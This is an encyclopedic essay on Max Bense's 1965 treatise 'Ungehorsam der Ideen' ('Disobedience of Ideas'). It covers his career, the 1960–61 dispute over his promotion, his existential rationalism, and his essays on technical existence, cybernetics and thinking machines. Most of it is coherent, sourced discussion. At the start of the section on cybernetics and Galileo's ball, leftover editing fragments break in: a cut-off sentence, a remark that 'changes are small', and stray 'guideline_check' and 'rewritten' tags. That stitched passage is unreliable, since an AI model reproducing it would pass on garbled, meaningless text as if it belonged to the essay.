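# Max Bense's "Ungehorsam der Ideen" (1965) on intelligence and the technical world

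## Max Bense and his 1965 treatise

*Ungehorsam der Ideen* ("Disobedience of Ideas") is a 1965 treatise by the German philosopher Max Bense (1910–1990). Its subtitle, *Abschließender Traktat über Intelligenz und technische Welt*, means "Concluding Tract on Intelligence and the Technical World". Bense used "technical world" to mean the artificial environment of machines, processes and organisations that people now inhabit. The Cologne and Berlin publisher Kiepenheuer & Witsch published the treatise as a small-format book of 96 pages. In 1997 Elisabeth Walther, Bense's collaborator and later his wife, reprinted it as the last piece in volume 1 of his *Ausgewählte Schriften*, a four-volume selection of his writings.

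The word "concluding" implies earlier tracts, and the 1965 book probably completes a series that Bense began in 1955 with *Descartes und die Folgen* ("Descartes and the Consequences"), subtitled "a topical tract". He labelled *Ein Geräusch in der Straße* ("A Noise in the Street", 1960) its second part. A senior official held the 1960 book against Bense in a dispute over his promotion, and one of Bense's students later described the 1965 treatise as Bense's reply.

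### Career

Bense came from Strasbourg, then a German city, and studied physics, mathematics, philosophy and geology. He took his doctorate at Bonn in 1937 with a thesis on quantum mechanics. Under the Nazi regime he did not get his habilitation, the second German qualification for university teaching. Two sources give different reasons, which may both be true. Günter Pritschow, rector of the University of Stuttgart, said in a speech for Bense's ninetieth birthday that candidates had to spend half a year at an *Ordensburg*, a Nazi party training school, and Bense refused to go. The speech appears in *Zum Gedenken an Max Bense* by Gunzenhäuser, Pritschow and colleagues (2000). *Max Bense*, a page on the arts wiki Monoskop, attributes this to his opposition to "German physics", the movement that rejected relativity theory because Einstein was Jewish. Bense went to work as an industrial physicist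 for I.G. Farben in Leverkusen. He wanted to leave for America in 1939, but the war stopped him. He served as a soldier, trained as a meteorologist and from 1942 worked in an electromedical institute.

After the war Bense became chief administrator of the University of Jena, in the Soviet occupation zone, and completed his habilitation there in 1946. He left on the last day of the summer semester of 1948, just after lecturing to students of all faculties against the theses of the Soviet philosopher Alexandrov. He had no post in the West and could not take his belongings. The authorities in the East attacked him at length, and Pritschow counted this as the first "Fall Bense", or Bense affair.

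The Technical College of Stuttgart was then looking for a philosopher who knew the natural sciences. Three men applied: Bense and the physicists Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Pascual Jordan. As Pritschow told the story, the successful candidate had to be a Protestant and a Swabian with no Nazi past, and Bense did not qualify as a Swabian until a physicist on the staff recalled that Strasbourg had once belonged to the Duchy of Swabia. Bense could also have had a post at Tübingen, an old university with strong historical humanities, but he preferred engineers. He began in Stuttgart as a guest professor in the summer of 1949 and became an associate professor (*außerordentlicher Professor*) in the winter of 1950/51. The University of Stuttgart names him on its *Institute* page as the first professor of its philosophy institute.

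Bense's main lecture took place on Mondays at a quarter past five for almost 25 years, and the engineers, architects, mathematicians and art students who came were glad to find a seat. Rul Gunzenhäuser, who attended as a mathematics student and became a computer scientist, later listed the subjects he had encountered each year. For 1955 he listed Descartes and rationalism alongside cybernetics and "thinking machines", with Bense and the French computing pioneer Louis Couffignal as teachers. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system returns part of its output to its input and so corrects its own course, as a thermostat does. From 1954 to 1958 Bense also taught "information" at the Ulm School of Design, where some students found him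 too demanding, according to Oswald in *Max Bense and the Information Aesthetics*.

Sources disagree about when Bense became a full professor. Monoskop gives 1963. Pritschow, speaking as head of the university, gave 18 May 1966 and said this was sixteen years after Bense became an associate professor, which fits the other dates. The university's date is the better one, and it means that Bense published "Ungehorsam der Ideen" before the promotion.

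### Technology and the "Christian West"

Bense's views gave offence partly because of the culture in which he voiced them. Horst Thomé, a literary historian who spoke at the same memorial event, described West Germany after 1945 as a society that restored order by acting as if nothing had happened. It drew on the parts of its heritage that the Nazis seemed to have left undamaged. One was Goethe, whose bicentenary in 1949 became the occasion for a cult of inwardness and humanity, the supposedly real Germany that a few criminals had obscured for a time. The other was the *christliches Abendland*, the "Christian West". West Germans could use this slogan to join the Western alliance on conservative terms, rejecting Nazism, communism and the looser morals of democratic societies all at once.

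Both appeals led back to a world before industry, so their defenders set traditional values against science, machines, the big city and economic materialism. Meanwhile, industrial productivity was making the country prosperous and fairly stable. Thomé suggested that Bense raised a sensitive issue of the period when he asked people to organise technical progress deliberately, since the cultural institutions were denying the process that the new society depended on. This is a historian's conjecture; Thomé came to Stuttgart in 1993 and never met Bense.

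Christoph Hubig, who held the Stuttgart chair in philosophy of science from the 1990s, set out the argument behind Bense's opposition to the postwar humanists. They separated culture, where they located values, from a merely technical civilisation with its supposed practical constraints. On Hubig's account, that separation had left technology without direction and helped to produce the barbarism that the talk of values then covered up. Some of Bense's opponents held that inherited values stand above history and can therefore be used to judge technical civilisation. Others objected to his cold dissection of past cultures, because they saw texts and monuments as expressions of human intentions from which people should still learn. A third objection was that his idea of reason was imperialistic towards everything spontaneous and emotional in human beings. This objection is the hardest to dismiss,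 and Bense's philosophy was partly an attempt to meet it, since it gave the individual who feels and chooses as large a place as proof.

Bense's position left him isolated. Bonitz (2024), in *Diskursive Unruhe*, a study of Bense from 1945 to 1956, found that his atheism and anti-Bolshevism made him suspect in both East and West. He also taught philosophy where it was a niche subject. Bonitz compared him with two other philosophers of the time. Theodor W. Adorno, back from exile in California, worked at the well-funded Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, while Martin Heidegger acted cautiously and out of public view. Bense, by contrast, immediately sought publicity and wrote largely positively about technology. Around 1950 he tried to start a correspondence with each of them, but neither showed much interest.

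### Existential rationalism

Bense called his philosophy existential rationalism and set it out in a short manifesto, the *Manifest des existentiellen Rationalismus* (1951). The name joins two traditions that are usually opposed, and Bense wanted to keep both. Rationalists trust in proof, calculation and planned order, while existentialists start from the individual, who has a limited life, must choose, and cannot hand the choice over to a system.

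Bense took the link between them from the seventeenth-century French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes. Descartes doubted everything he could until he was certain that he was thinking and therefore existed, and he tried to prove the rest from there. Bense had written about him in *Der neue Rationalismus* (1950), a newspaper essay for the 300th anniversary of Descartes's death. In the manifesto, Bense called philosophy a "method of escaping" that consists in an endless coordination of doubt and proof.

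Hubig explained how proof and doubt work together. A proof settles a question, but only within the domain for which its terms are defined. Doubt begins when the person using the proof remembers that they are finite and refuses to treat a result from that domain as a truth about everything. To use an example that is not Bense's own, one can prove that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees if one accepts Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, but the sum is different in geometries that drop the axiom. On Hubig's reading, Bense thought that mathematics itself rests on choices and decisions, so it can never become the universal science that Leibniz hoped for, but one can still use it as an instrument while giving it up as an ideology.

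The manifesto is also political. Bense wrote that philosophy should help people escape "destruction" and "exploitation", of minds as well as of goods. He had in mind those who use power to impose ideologies that forbid doubt, such as theologies. Although he defended the individual, his remedy was organisation. He meant a continuing activity of arranging and adjusting things so that individual lives can go on, not bureaucracy, which he regarded as one more rigid order. He defined existence in similar terms, as an "individuated reality of functions and processes".

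The two halves may not be fully consistent. Organisation regulates people, while existence in Bense's sense requires them to project their own lives into the world. Bense himself called this a paradox, and Hubig compared his stance with that of Albert Camus, whose Sisyphus keeps working at a task he knows he cannot finish. Walther put it more simply in a 2007 interview that Bonitz quotes, saying that reason always belongs to someone who exists and cannot be separated from that person.

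### The "Fall Bense"

Bense's existential rationalism brought him into conflict with the state government because it led him to deny God. He argued that if a person has to realise an ethical life by free choice, there must be no God who has settled the matter beforehand. Günter Ropohl, a mechanical engineering student who later became a professor, wrote this thesis down in Bense's lectures on ethics in the summer of 1959. Bense published the lecture material the following year in *Ein Geräusch in der Straße*.

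In the memorial volume by Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, Ropohl described what followed. In 1960 the senate of the Technical College voted unanimously to propose Bense for a full professorship. That December, Autenrieth, a senior official in the state ministry of culture, told a half-public meeting of the governing Christian Democrats that the college had a chair with a "steep slope towards the East" and that the ministry had refused to promote a professor known for writings hostile to religion. A local branch of the party then accused the unnamed professor of sympathy with the Soviet system, citing a quotation that, according to Ropohl, somebody had made up. The state premier, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, later Federal Chancellor, complained that someone at a university in the state was talking about the state in a "nihilistic and atheistic" way.

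The accusation of communism was odd, because Bense had fled the Soviet zone and had placed existential rationality above both "the myth of Christianity" and the dictatorship of the proletariat in his published work. But as long as the accusers did not say whom they meant, his defenders could not cite these facts without seeming to concede that the description fitted him.

The students called a general assembly in January 1961, and Autenrieth came. He first equated the eastern slope with atheism, which he called one of the East's most dangerous weapons. When this found little support, he said that the professor's work lacked quality, and the professors and students in the hall protested loudly. Finally he appealed to his conscience as a Christian and cited a lecturer who had called the words of Jesus "I am the way, the truth and the life" a formula unworthy of human beings. Ropohl stood up,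 said that the quotation distorted the sense, and announced that he would read the whole passage from Max Bense's *Ein Geräusch in der Straße*. The passage was about the connection between a monopoly on truth and the presumption of power. Autenrieth replied that he had not understood it. On a tape of the meeting, Autenrieth can be heard whispering to the chairman that Bense's name had now come up, which he had not wanted.

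Once the name was public, colleagues and former students could answer from Bense's own books, and the campaign soon collapsed. Nobody could deny his atheism, but even the Christian Democrats had to admit that the constitution protected his freedom to teach it. In March 1961 a Social Democrat in the state parliament proposed a second chair of philosophy for balance. The college got one, and it went to Robert Spaemann, from Catholic Münster, whom people privately called the "Anti-Bense". The Christian Democrats found out too late that he belonged to the Catholic left.

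Ropohl was a partisan witness. He was the hero of his own story, which he told nearly forty years later and used to attack the politics of the 1990s. But he cited newspapers and a student magazine from 1960 and 1961 for the main statements, and the university's dates confirm that the promotion took years. Monoskop traces the delay to a public quarrel in 1955 over Bense's attack on the myths of postwar German culture. The two accounts are compatible if Bense made enemies in that quarrel who then blocked his promotion in 1960.

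Ropohl also connected the affair with the treatise. He wrote that Bense kept silent while it lasted and reaffirmed his position after his attackers had lost, and he cited *Ungehorsam der Ideen* for this. He dated the book to 1962, but the German National Library lists it under 1965. The mistake may have arisen because Kiepenheuer & Witsch published two other books by Bense in 1962. The correct date weakens the link somewhat, because the treatise appeared four years after the assembly and so was hardly an immediate reply. Ropohl also quoted no passage from it, but his remark is good evidence of how Bense's students understood the title.

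### The two meanings of "Intelligenz"

The German word *Intelligenz* in the subtitle can mean either the faculty of intelligence or the educated class, the people who live by intellectual work. The tract can therefore be about the relation of either thinking or thinkers to the technical world. This ambiguity is lost in English, which uses "intelligence" for the faculty and "intelligentsia", borrowed from Russian, for the class.

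Bense often used *Intelligenz* in the second sense, to mean a group of people. Such a group was the target of one of his postwar satires, "Bonaventura's Speeches on the German *Intelligenz*". In *Technical Existence* (2020), the English version of a 1949 essay by Bense, the translator William Stewart wrote "a calm intelligentsia" and put the German word beside it in brackets. Gunzenhäuser (1990) reported Bense's demand that a technical and social ideal of education complete the classical Christian and humanist one, so that the *Intelligenz* which produces ideas, values and truths would have the maturity and clarity that the technical world requires. Here, too, the word appears to refer to people.

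In that last case the word also suggests the faculty, since thought can be mature and clear just as thinkers can. Bense held that reason cannot be separated from the person who reasons, so he had little reason to choose between the two senses, and the main title suits either. Ideas can disobey because thinking follows its own rules whatever the authorities want, or because people such as Bense, a professor in Stuttgart, refuse to keep their ideas to themselves.

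## 1949 to 1955: the essays on technical existence and thinking machines

Bense described the technical world in "Technische Existenz" ("Technical Existence"), the title essay of a collection published in Stuttgart in 1949, sixteen years before the treatise. The essay is about technology older than computers, that of factories, railways, mines and laboratories. Stewart noted that Bense published nothing on cybernetics until two years later, in *The Higher Forms Are Also the Weaker Ones* (2020), the introduction to his English translation. Bense wrote an essay on cybernetics in 1951 and a foreword to a book about computers in 1955.

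### The technical world as a fact

Bense began the essay by listing what the technical world contains, including not only machines, gears and factories but also timetables, unions, firms, secretaries and institute directors. He wrote that people now live in "a network of visible and invisible functions and relations" rather than among landscapes and gardens. Railway passengers, for instance, can see the rails and the trains but not the schedule that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track, though they depend on the schedule just as much.

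Bense called the technical world an undeniable reality, as opposed to a draft that someone can revise or reject. People cannot escape it by withdrawing, because its effects reach them wherever they go. They are "the captive guests of everything we have created". They also cannot think their way back to a human world that technology has not changed, a point Hubig explained in the memorial volume by Gunzenhäuser and colleagues. Phenomenologists, philosophers who study experience as it presents itself, "bracket" its empirical and psychological side in the hope of finding human intention in its original form. Bense thought that technology had changed the human world irreversibly, so no original form remained to find. The technical world may still wear what he called the masks of nature or culture, as when walkers take a planted forest for wilderness.

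Stewart summed up the underlying claim by calling technology a "historical a priori" for human beings. Technology arose in history, but it precedes the thinking of anyone alive now and shapes what they can think.

The claim is too strong if it means that people cannot refuse anything technical, since governments ban pesticides and close mines. Bense used milder language three years later. In a 1952 essay on the "spiritual purity" of technology, quoted at length in Walther's *Die Entwicklung der Ästhetik im Werk von Max Bense* (1993), he wrote that people made the technical world and have the power to change it. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one is about the whole and the later one about its parts. A society can replace one power station with another or do without a particular machine, but it cannot go back to living without technology. Bense's ethics requires this reading,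 because setting limits would be pointless if nobody could reject anything.

### Theory and technical existence

Bense then argued that people have produced this world without being able to master it intellectually. They may go on perfecting it, he wrote, but they cannot perfect the human being who has to live in it. He traced this failure to a missing theory, without which people also lack a clear basis for ethical judgements that fit their world.

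Bense wanted a theory that would describe exactly how things of thought turn into artificial things, a process he called "obligating realisation". To take an example that is not his, an engineer's equations for the strength of a beam are at first only thoughts. Once a town has built a bridge from them and laid its roads to fit, everyone has to take the bridge into account. The theory would also include a history, an "archaeology of the technical world" that would identify the stages of that world's development and show where each earlier view of the world had ended. People who understood why those views had ended could then stop mourning what he called the luxury of the old ideologies.

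Bense gave theory this role because he thought it had replaced ceremony and convention as the foundation of civilisation. Gunzenhäuser reported Bense's conclusion that the technical world would fall apart if its theory did. This is plausible for a society. A village can farm by custom as long as the work stays the same, but a power grid will sometimes fail in new ways, so it needs people who understand why it behaves as it does. The claim is much less plausible for individuals, since most people use electricity contentedly without knowing any physics. Bense would probably have answered that they use the technical world without being at home in it.

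Bense therefore needed a name for the person who is at home in the technical world, and he built it from the word *Geist* (mind or intellect). To have *Geist*, he wrote, is to have thoughts that give meaning to our actions and richness to our existence. Technology is its direct creation. He called someone who is essentially *Geist*, and who is distinguished by possessing theorems, a "technical intelligence", so *Intelligenz* here means a thinking person. Such a person can live in the technical world only as "existence", which Bense defined as a life that knows its own condition and works on it tirelessly to assert and understand itself. Technical existence is this kind of life, lived by someone who also has a specialist's job to do. The definition already joins theory to the finite individual, as existential rationalism would do in 1951.

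Few people possess theorems, so the definition seems to favour an elite. A critic made this objection in *Max Bense* (1954), an article in the American magazine *Partisan Review*. Bense wanted scholars and artists to join scientists, mathematicians and engineers among the age's leading planners. The critic thought that this indirectly revived Plato's rule of the wise, and called Bense's programme a "planned economy of the mind" with no clear purpose. He also found it contradictory, because technological thinking treats things as equivalent and replaceable, while an elite depends on rank.

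Other parts of the 1949 book answer some of this. Stewart (2020), in *»Anerkannt oder Ruiniert«*, quoted a speech from it, made "before the ruins and coffins" of the war. In the speech, Bense asked intellectuals to leave their "poor solitude" and accept responsibility in public for a world they had helped to produce. They could no longer be only poets, scholars or inventors and would have to combine these roles in an "encyclopaedic" life. This responsibility does not entitle anyone to rule, and intellectuals who speak in public also expose themselves to contradiction. But a public without theory could hardly judge what they said, so the answer works only if many more people receive the education that Bense had in mind.

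### Technical education

Bense thought that the education of his time produced specialists but did little to turn technical training into an understanding of what the technical world is for. He called the specialist training functional education, which allows people to fill a place in the world competently. He wanted to keep it and add an education that preserves the power to create thoughts, knowledge and actions. His examples of these were aesthetic, ethical, technical and, although he was an atheist, religious. An engineer with both kinds of education could not only calculate the load on a dam, which requires only functional education, but also ask how the dam would affect the valley and whether to build it.

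The purpose was partly psychological. As technical products became more complicated and sensitive, Bense expected people to feel an "intellectual unease" about living among them, and he hoped education would make people resilient enough not to feel it. He did not expect turning away from technology to end the unease.

In Stuttgart he put some of this into practice. With the literary scholar Fritz Martini he founded a *Studium Generale*, a programme of general studies, which Bense directed in the early 1950s. Pritschow recalled that it aimed to connect the sciences, engineering and architecture with the humanities and to make engineers aware of their responsibility to society. That describes only half of Bense's plan, since he thought humanists also needed technical theory. Similar programmes existed elsewhere in West Germany. According to Pritschow, universities gave up such efforts in the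 1970s and 1980s, largely to shorten degrees.

### The limiting ethos

Bense's other remedy was ethical. He wanted technical education to develop an ethos that keeps in view the possibility of technical self-destruction and what he called the "technical limit of reality", because he thought the ethical tradition had fallen behind the aesthetic one and even two world wars had not changed this. In his image, drawn from the Ten Commandments, people would set up a tablet of technology to limit which technical ideas they turn into reality, beside the tablet of morality that limits their actions.

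The two tablets cover different cases. Ordinary morality forbids someone to poison a neighbour, but it offers less guidance to careful, well-meaning people who want to build a chemical plant whose failure could poison a town. Bense wanted a rule for the second case. He based it on the fragility of both the technical structure and the people who live in it, which he expected to force those people into a "limiting ethos". The reason for restraint comes from the technical world itself, so he needed no divine command.

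Hubig explained the limits differently. On his reading, physics and technology control only parts of reality, and practical understanding cannot keep up with theory. Full rational control is therefore out of reach, and people have to restrain themselves. The passage that Gunzenhäuser quoted from the essay more directly supports fragility as the reason, but the two reasons fit together, because a fragile system is most dangerous to people who do not fully understand it.

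Hubig also denied that Bense's argument ends in restraint. Bense took the idea that ethics is self-limitation from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, but rejected Kierkegaard's next step, the leap into religion. He also didn't call for general modesty about technology, as the philosopher Hans Jonas later did, but kept trying to make the technical world habitable. The text supports Hubig here, because Bense wrote that the limiting ethos would ethically perfect the technical world. The limits he had in mind were meant to help people use technology.

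The argument's weak point is that human fragility is a reason to set limits but doesn't determine where they should be. Stopping a technical idea can also endanger people, for example if a town goes without a dam and then floods. Someone has to compare the dangers, and for that Bense relied on the theory he had just said was missing.

### Cybernetics and Galileo's ball

text's absence of one, so none is used.
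- The original was already plain, so the changes are small.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In 1951 Bense published "Kybernetik oder Die Metatechnik einer Maschine" ("Cybernetics, or the Metatechnics of a Machine"). He had used the word "metatechnics" in his 1950 book *Literaturmetaphysik*, where he wrote that theory is concerned as much with the metatechnics of machines as with the existence of the people who make and use them. He apparently modeled the word on "metaphysics", to mean a philosophical account of what machines are.

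Cybernetics gave Bense a new kind of machine to think about. Von Herrmann, in *Einführung* (2025), traced its idea of behaviour to a 1943 paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They defined an object's behaviour by how its output relates to its input, whatever the object consists of. They could therefore class a cat chasing a mouse with a machine that moves towards a light, without claiming that cats and machines are alike in nature. A few years later Henry Singleton, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built such a machine for demonstrations, a small three-wheeled cart with photocells and two feedback circuits. It could seek a lamp like a moth or flee from it like a bedbug.

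Bense concluded that technology now extended "under the skin of the world", that one could no longer consider it apart from social, ideological and biological processes, and that even literature, art and music were taking on its features. In 1949 he had described a network that surrounds people, and in 1951 one that also enters what they do and think. By 1952 he was predicting that cybernetics would become the queen of the sciences, in which all the others share. Walther recalled that people criticised this at the time because they did not understand it, or did not want to.

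The essay's Galileo example brings thinking itself into the comparison. One process appears in it in two forms, as reasoning about a triangle and as a ball rolling down an inclined plane. Galileo's work on falling bodies shows how the two can correspond. In modern terms, a ball that starts from rest and gains speed evenly has the speed *v* = *at* after a time *t*, where *a* is its constant acceleration. Draw a right-angled triangle with the time along one side and the final speed along the other. Its area is half the product of the two sides:

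½ × *t* × *at* = ½*at*²

This is also the distance the ball has travelled. If the time doubles, both sides of the triangle double and its area quadruples, so the ball should roll four times as far in two seconds as in one. Galileo reported in *Two New Sciences* (1638) that distances did grow with the square of the time when he rolled a bronze ball down a groove and timed it by weighing water running from a vessel.

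One can therefore find the answer either by reasoning about the triangle or by releasing the ball and measuring the distance. The ball serves as a very simple computer for squares, with time as its input and distance as its output. The two processes share only a structure, in which each step in one matches a step in the other; the ball itself resembles neither a triangle nor a geometer.

Bense inferred that machines can reproduce thought. If a piece of reasoning and a physical process can have the same structure, an engineer can build and run a process that matches a given piece of reasoning. The inference holds for formalised thinking such as long division, which has definite starting points and exact rules for each step. A machine needs only physical states that stand for the numbers and change according to the rules. Galileo's ball can do just one calculation, but in 1936 the British mathematician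 Alan Turing had described a single machine that could follow any such set of rules.

The example does not support taking the inference any further, because it starts after Galileo had done the hardest part of his thinking. In 1604 he still believed that a falling body gains speed in proportion to the distance it has fallen, and he settled on time only later. A triangle with distance along its side is just as easy to draw, and its geometry is equally sound, but it describes the wrong motion. Galileo could not find out which triangle to draw by reasoning inside one. He had to guess, doubt and test, and the example includes no process that corresponds to these. Bense's own rationalism, which confines each proof to its domain, points to the same gap.

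The East German philosopher Georg Klaus set a different limit on what machines can reproduce. Baranowsky (1963), in *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)*, quoted his view that thinking belongs to the highest form of matter in motion, so a model from a lower level can repeat only "analogous structures", not the essence of thinking. But in arithmetic an analogous structure is enough, because a machine that reproduces the structure of a sum has done the sum. For the rest of thinking, Klaus assumed the very point in dispute, that lower forms of matter cannot reproduce it.

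Baranowsky himself predicted that a machine would be capable of any amount of logic but would never have "ideas". He said it could not, for example, break off an astronomical calculation because it had thought of slowing down a movement of a violin sonata. Programs have since composed music and found proofs that no mathematician had thought of, so machines can do more than the Galileo example suggests. They still run on exact rules, but these are largely rules for learning from examples, and nobody has had to write down how to compose. Bense was therefore right about more than formalised thinking, although his argument covers only formalised thinking.

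### The foreword to "Denkmaschinen"

Bense turned from this argument to actual computers in his foreword to *Denkmaschinen* ("Thinking Machines", 1955), Elisabeth Walther's translation of a book by Louis Couffignal, then director of the Institut Blaise Pascal in Paris. Couffignal discussed machines that add and write, then machines that read and select, then universal calculating machines, and asked whether machines can think. Gunzenhäuser called *Denkmaschinen* the first German publication to treat the new machines as more than a matter of logic and engineering.

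In the foreword Bense declared that the construction of the great mathematical machines, not the invention of the atomic bomb, was the decisive technical event of the age. West Germans had reason to find this strange, since they were rebuilding an economy based on conventional machinery and feared a nuclear war. Bense argued that technology had acquired a new field of tasks and almost "a new meaning". Classical machines produce energy and do work, while the new ones use the physics of electrons to make information and communication possible.

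The two classes of machine differ in what people want from them. People judge a steam engine by how much work it does for its fuel. A computer also uses energy, but an efficient computer and a wasteful one have done the same job if they print the same sum. Some machines belong to both classes, as Bense noted of the car in 1970. The atomic bomb belongs with the older technology because it releases energy, though on an unprecedented scale. Computers enter activities that energy machines had left to people, so Bense thought technology was reaching deeper into social and intellectual life than ever before. He called this a new stage of the technical world.

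Bense was ranking kinds of change, and a ranking by possible harm would have put the bomb first. But the use of computers in nuclear defence soon provided evidence for his view. Baranowsky, who quoted the foreword, described the American air surveillance system of the early 1960s. Its computer checked radar reports of possible attackers, weighed the military risk, notified the president and could put the nuclear defences on alert. People still formally decided about war and peace, but Baranowsky thought they had in practice shifted the decision to a machine without a conscience.

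Bense also predicted that computers would spread a general intellectual unrest. People regard intellectual work as a human privilege, he explained, and the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal had located human dignity in thought. A machine that does such work seems to diminish both. Bense hesitated over how seriously to take this threat, writing that the name "thinking machines" was perhaps somewhat exaggerated but that the machines deserved it "with some justification".

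Pascal's example suggests that the injury is avoidable. He built one of the first mechanical calculators, and he noted in the *Pensées* that its effects come closer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing in it lets us attribute a will to it, as we do to animals. He could admire the machine and keep his view of human dignity because he took thought to include more than calculation. Baranowsky argued that a partial copy of the brain does not devalue the brain, particularly since human beings made the copy.

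Baranowsky quoted Wiener as warning that people want a mechanical slave to be both clever and obedient but cannot fully have both, a worry that had little to do with dignity.

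## 1965: what the treatise says about intelligence and the technical world

Bense published *Ungehorsam der Ideen* ("Disobedience of Ideas") in 1965, ten years after the foreword to *Denkmaschinen*. The title refers to disobedient ideas, whereas Wiener had worried about disobedient machines. That year Bense also published the 348-page *Aesthetica*, a small book about Brazil and a programme for computer graphics.

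The treatise is much less well documented than the essays before it. Gunzenhäuser and colleagues cite it once and use its title as a phrase twice, but don't quote from it. Monoskop links to reviews of several of Bense's books, but none of this one. Neither source gives the treatise's definition of *Intelligenz* or its list of chapters, though the German National Library has scanned the list. The evidence of what the treatise argues comes from people who knew Bense and from what he wrote shortly before and after it, so it supports only a partial account.

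One chapter of the treatise is most likely "Kunst und Intelligenz" ("Art and Intelligence"), which Monoskop lists as a 1965 essay on pages 350 to 361 of the first volume of the selected writings. That volume's contents list names seven works with their years. The treatise comes last and is the only one from 1965, and the essay has no entry of its own. However, a contents list can leave out a short separate piece. The chapter's argument can't be inferred from its title.

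### Whose disobedience

Udo Bayer, who attended Bense's colloquium, wrote in the memorial volume that Bense's life had exemplified the "fundamental disobedience of ideas" and set the thinking self against all forms of power. Ropohl ended his account of the Bense affair by predicting that the powers in business and politics will always feel threatened by "the freedom of theorems" and the disobedience of ideas. Both men meant disobedience to power, though Bayer saw it in the way a person lived and Ropohl linked it to theorems.

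A theorem is free in the sense that no authority can change whether it is true. The supporters of "German physics" could not make relativity false by keeping it out of lecture halls. But this freedom is compatible with obedience, because a government can use a theorem as easily as anyone else can.

The career of Andrei Sakharov, who appears in one of Bense's poems, shows the difference. Walther read the poem, "Self-Portrait with Sakharov", at the memorial event as an example of existential rationalism in poetic form. In it Bense set himself against power, "the thinking being against the believing one", and the principle of research against the "principle of hope", the title of the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch's main work. Sakharov was a Soviet physicist who helped design his country's hydrogen bomb and later became its best-known dissident. His physics served the state well, but the state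 lost control of him when he began to draw political conclusions and publish them. Ideas disobey only when somebody acts on them, so Bayer's reading is the better one. It also fits existential rationalism, in which a proof always needs a person who decides what to do with it.

That person does not have to belong to a rebellious class. Ropohl described Bense as the prototype of the left-wing intellectuals of the time, individualists who disliked every party organisation and each revolted alone. Bense had a low opinion of the *Intelligenz* as a group. Hermann Marx, who heard Bense lecture in Jena while studying law, recalled the satire in which Bonaventura addresses the apes after the Flood, which stands for the war. The apes' morality consists of being good gymnasts and keeping their balance above eternity. Educated people who had survived the dictatorship through agility could recognise themselves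 in the apes. If the educated class was usually this obedient, Bense was asking it for a disobedience he could not take for granted.

He had asked it of philosophers in *Umgang mit Philosophen* ("Dealings with Philosophers", 1947). There he wrote that a politician sees in the philosopher someone who warns against violence, a teacher sees a seducer of the young, a cleric sees the refuted proof of God, and a scientist sees someone who obscures his supposedly clear results and doubts his methods. The scientist's case matters for a tract about the technical world because it makes scientific authority as open to doubt as any other.

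### The argument about truth and power

The most direct evidence of the treatise's contents is Ropohl's remark that Bense reaffirmed his earlier position in it. *Ein Geräusch in der Straße* had set out that position, connecting a monopoly on truth with the presumption of power.

The 1951 manifesto helps to explain the connection. In it, Bense appealed to Descartes's method more than to his results. Leopold (2022), in *On the relationships between philosophy of technology, cybernetics, and aesthetics*, translates Bense's account of that method as "a negative and a positive thought movement: doubt and proof". People who claim to own the truth offer no proof of it and treat doubt as disloyalty rather than as a step in an inquiry. Without proof they cannot convince doubters, so they can secure agreement only by force or by keeping doubters out of positions where others would hear them.

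This is a good account of an institution that wants everyone to accept its doctrine, but it works less well as a general law. A small sect may be certain that it alone has the truth and still leave its neighbours in peace, and a government may tolerate every opinion as long as nobody acts on it. People can also exercise power without any doctrine, for example when an official delays a promotion and gives no reason. Bense identifies one source of oppression, the one he had met in both the Soviet zone and West Germany.

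Bense also argued, less convincingly, that ethical freedom leaves no room for God. In the wording that Ropohl took down, God *must not* exist (*darf nicht existieren*). This is a demand based on what Bense thought freedom requires, and the universe might not meet it. Immanuel Kant had argued from the needs of morality to the opposite conclusion, that we should postulate God. A believer can also reply that God might leave people to choose for themselves. By Bense's own rule, which confines a proof to the domain of its terms, he could conclude at most that nobody may appeal to God to settle another person's choice in advance. That is enough to defend disobedient ideas, and a believer could accept it.

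Thomé argued at the memorial event that thoughts change their content and function when they move into a new context. In the 1950s, official culture hid technical reason behind talk of values, so anyone who openly defended technical reason was in opposition. By 2000, he thought, innovation and efficiency had become the official values, and people used them to ask whether the cultural heritage was useful to Germany as a business location. Bense could then pass for a well-adapted scientist with private oddities. Thomé suspected that resistance now came from the learning Bense had considered obsolete, such as dead languages and forgotten controversies, because it preserves a way of life that might still be an alternative to the present one.

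Ropohl, who spoke the same evening, used Bense in the opposite way. Among the evils of the 1990s he listed the unrestrained innovation of technical products without regard for people's ability to adapt, and the running of universities by market criteria. An engineer by training, he appealed to critical reason in opposing both. He could do this because efficiency concerns only how to reach a goal with the fewest resources, while critical reason includes examining the goal itself. Bense had allowed for such an examination in 1949, when he demanded ethical limits on technical ideas.

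Thomé was right that praise of technology no longer offends anyone in power. But his objection refutes Bense only if *Intelligenz* means only skill with theorems. If it also includes doubt about what people do with the theorems, a technical thinker can still disobey.

### Intelligence as a rational and technical category

Bense had defined a "technical intelligence" in 1949 as a thinking person who possesses theorems. Two other works from around that time show why he thought reason and technology belong together.

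In his history of mathematics in art, also from 1949, Bense drew on Leibniz to describe two kinds of reduction. One turns the languages of the sciences into mathematical or formal language, and the other traces artistic forms back to geometry or arithmetic. According to Leopold, Bense concluded that every new style in art arrived together with mathematical methods that more or less explain its formal elements. Renaissance perspective fits this thesis very well because painters constructed it with the geometry of projection, but the distortions of Expressionist painting fit badly because no theorem determines how far to twist a face. Still, the thesis explains why Bense did not reserve rational intelligence for scientists, since on this view artists who worked with forms were using the same faculty.

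In his 1951 essay on cybernetics, Bense connected reason with machines, observing that engineers were converting principles of logic into technical ones. In propositional logic every statement is either true or false, just as a switch is either closed or open. If two switches are placed one after the other in a circuit, the lamp lights only when the first *and* the second are closed. If they are on separate branches, it lights when the first *or* the second is closed. Larger arrangements can carry out long chains of reasoning, so on this view reasoning is technical because people can build it. Bense added that the new machines had functions corresponding to abilities of human consciousness, such as memory, and that they blurred the line between material and non-material things.

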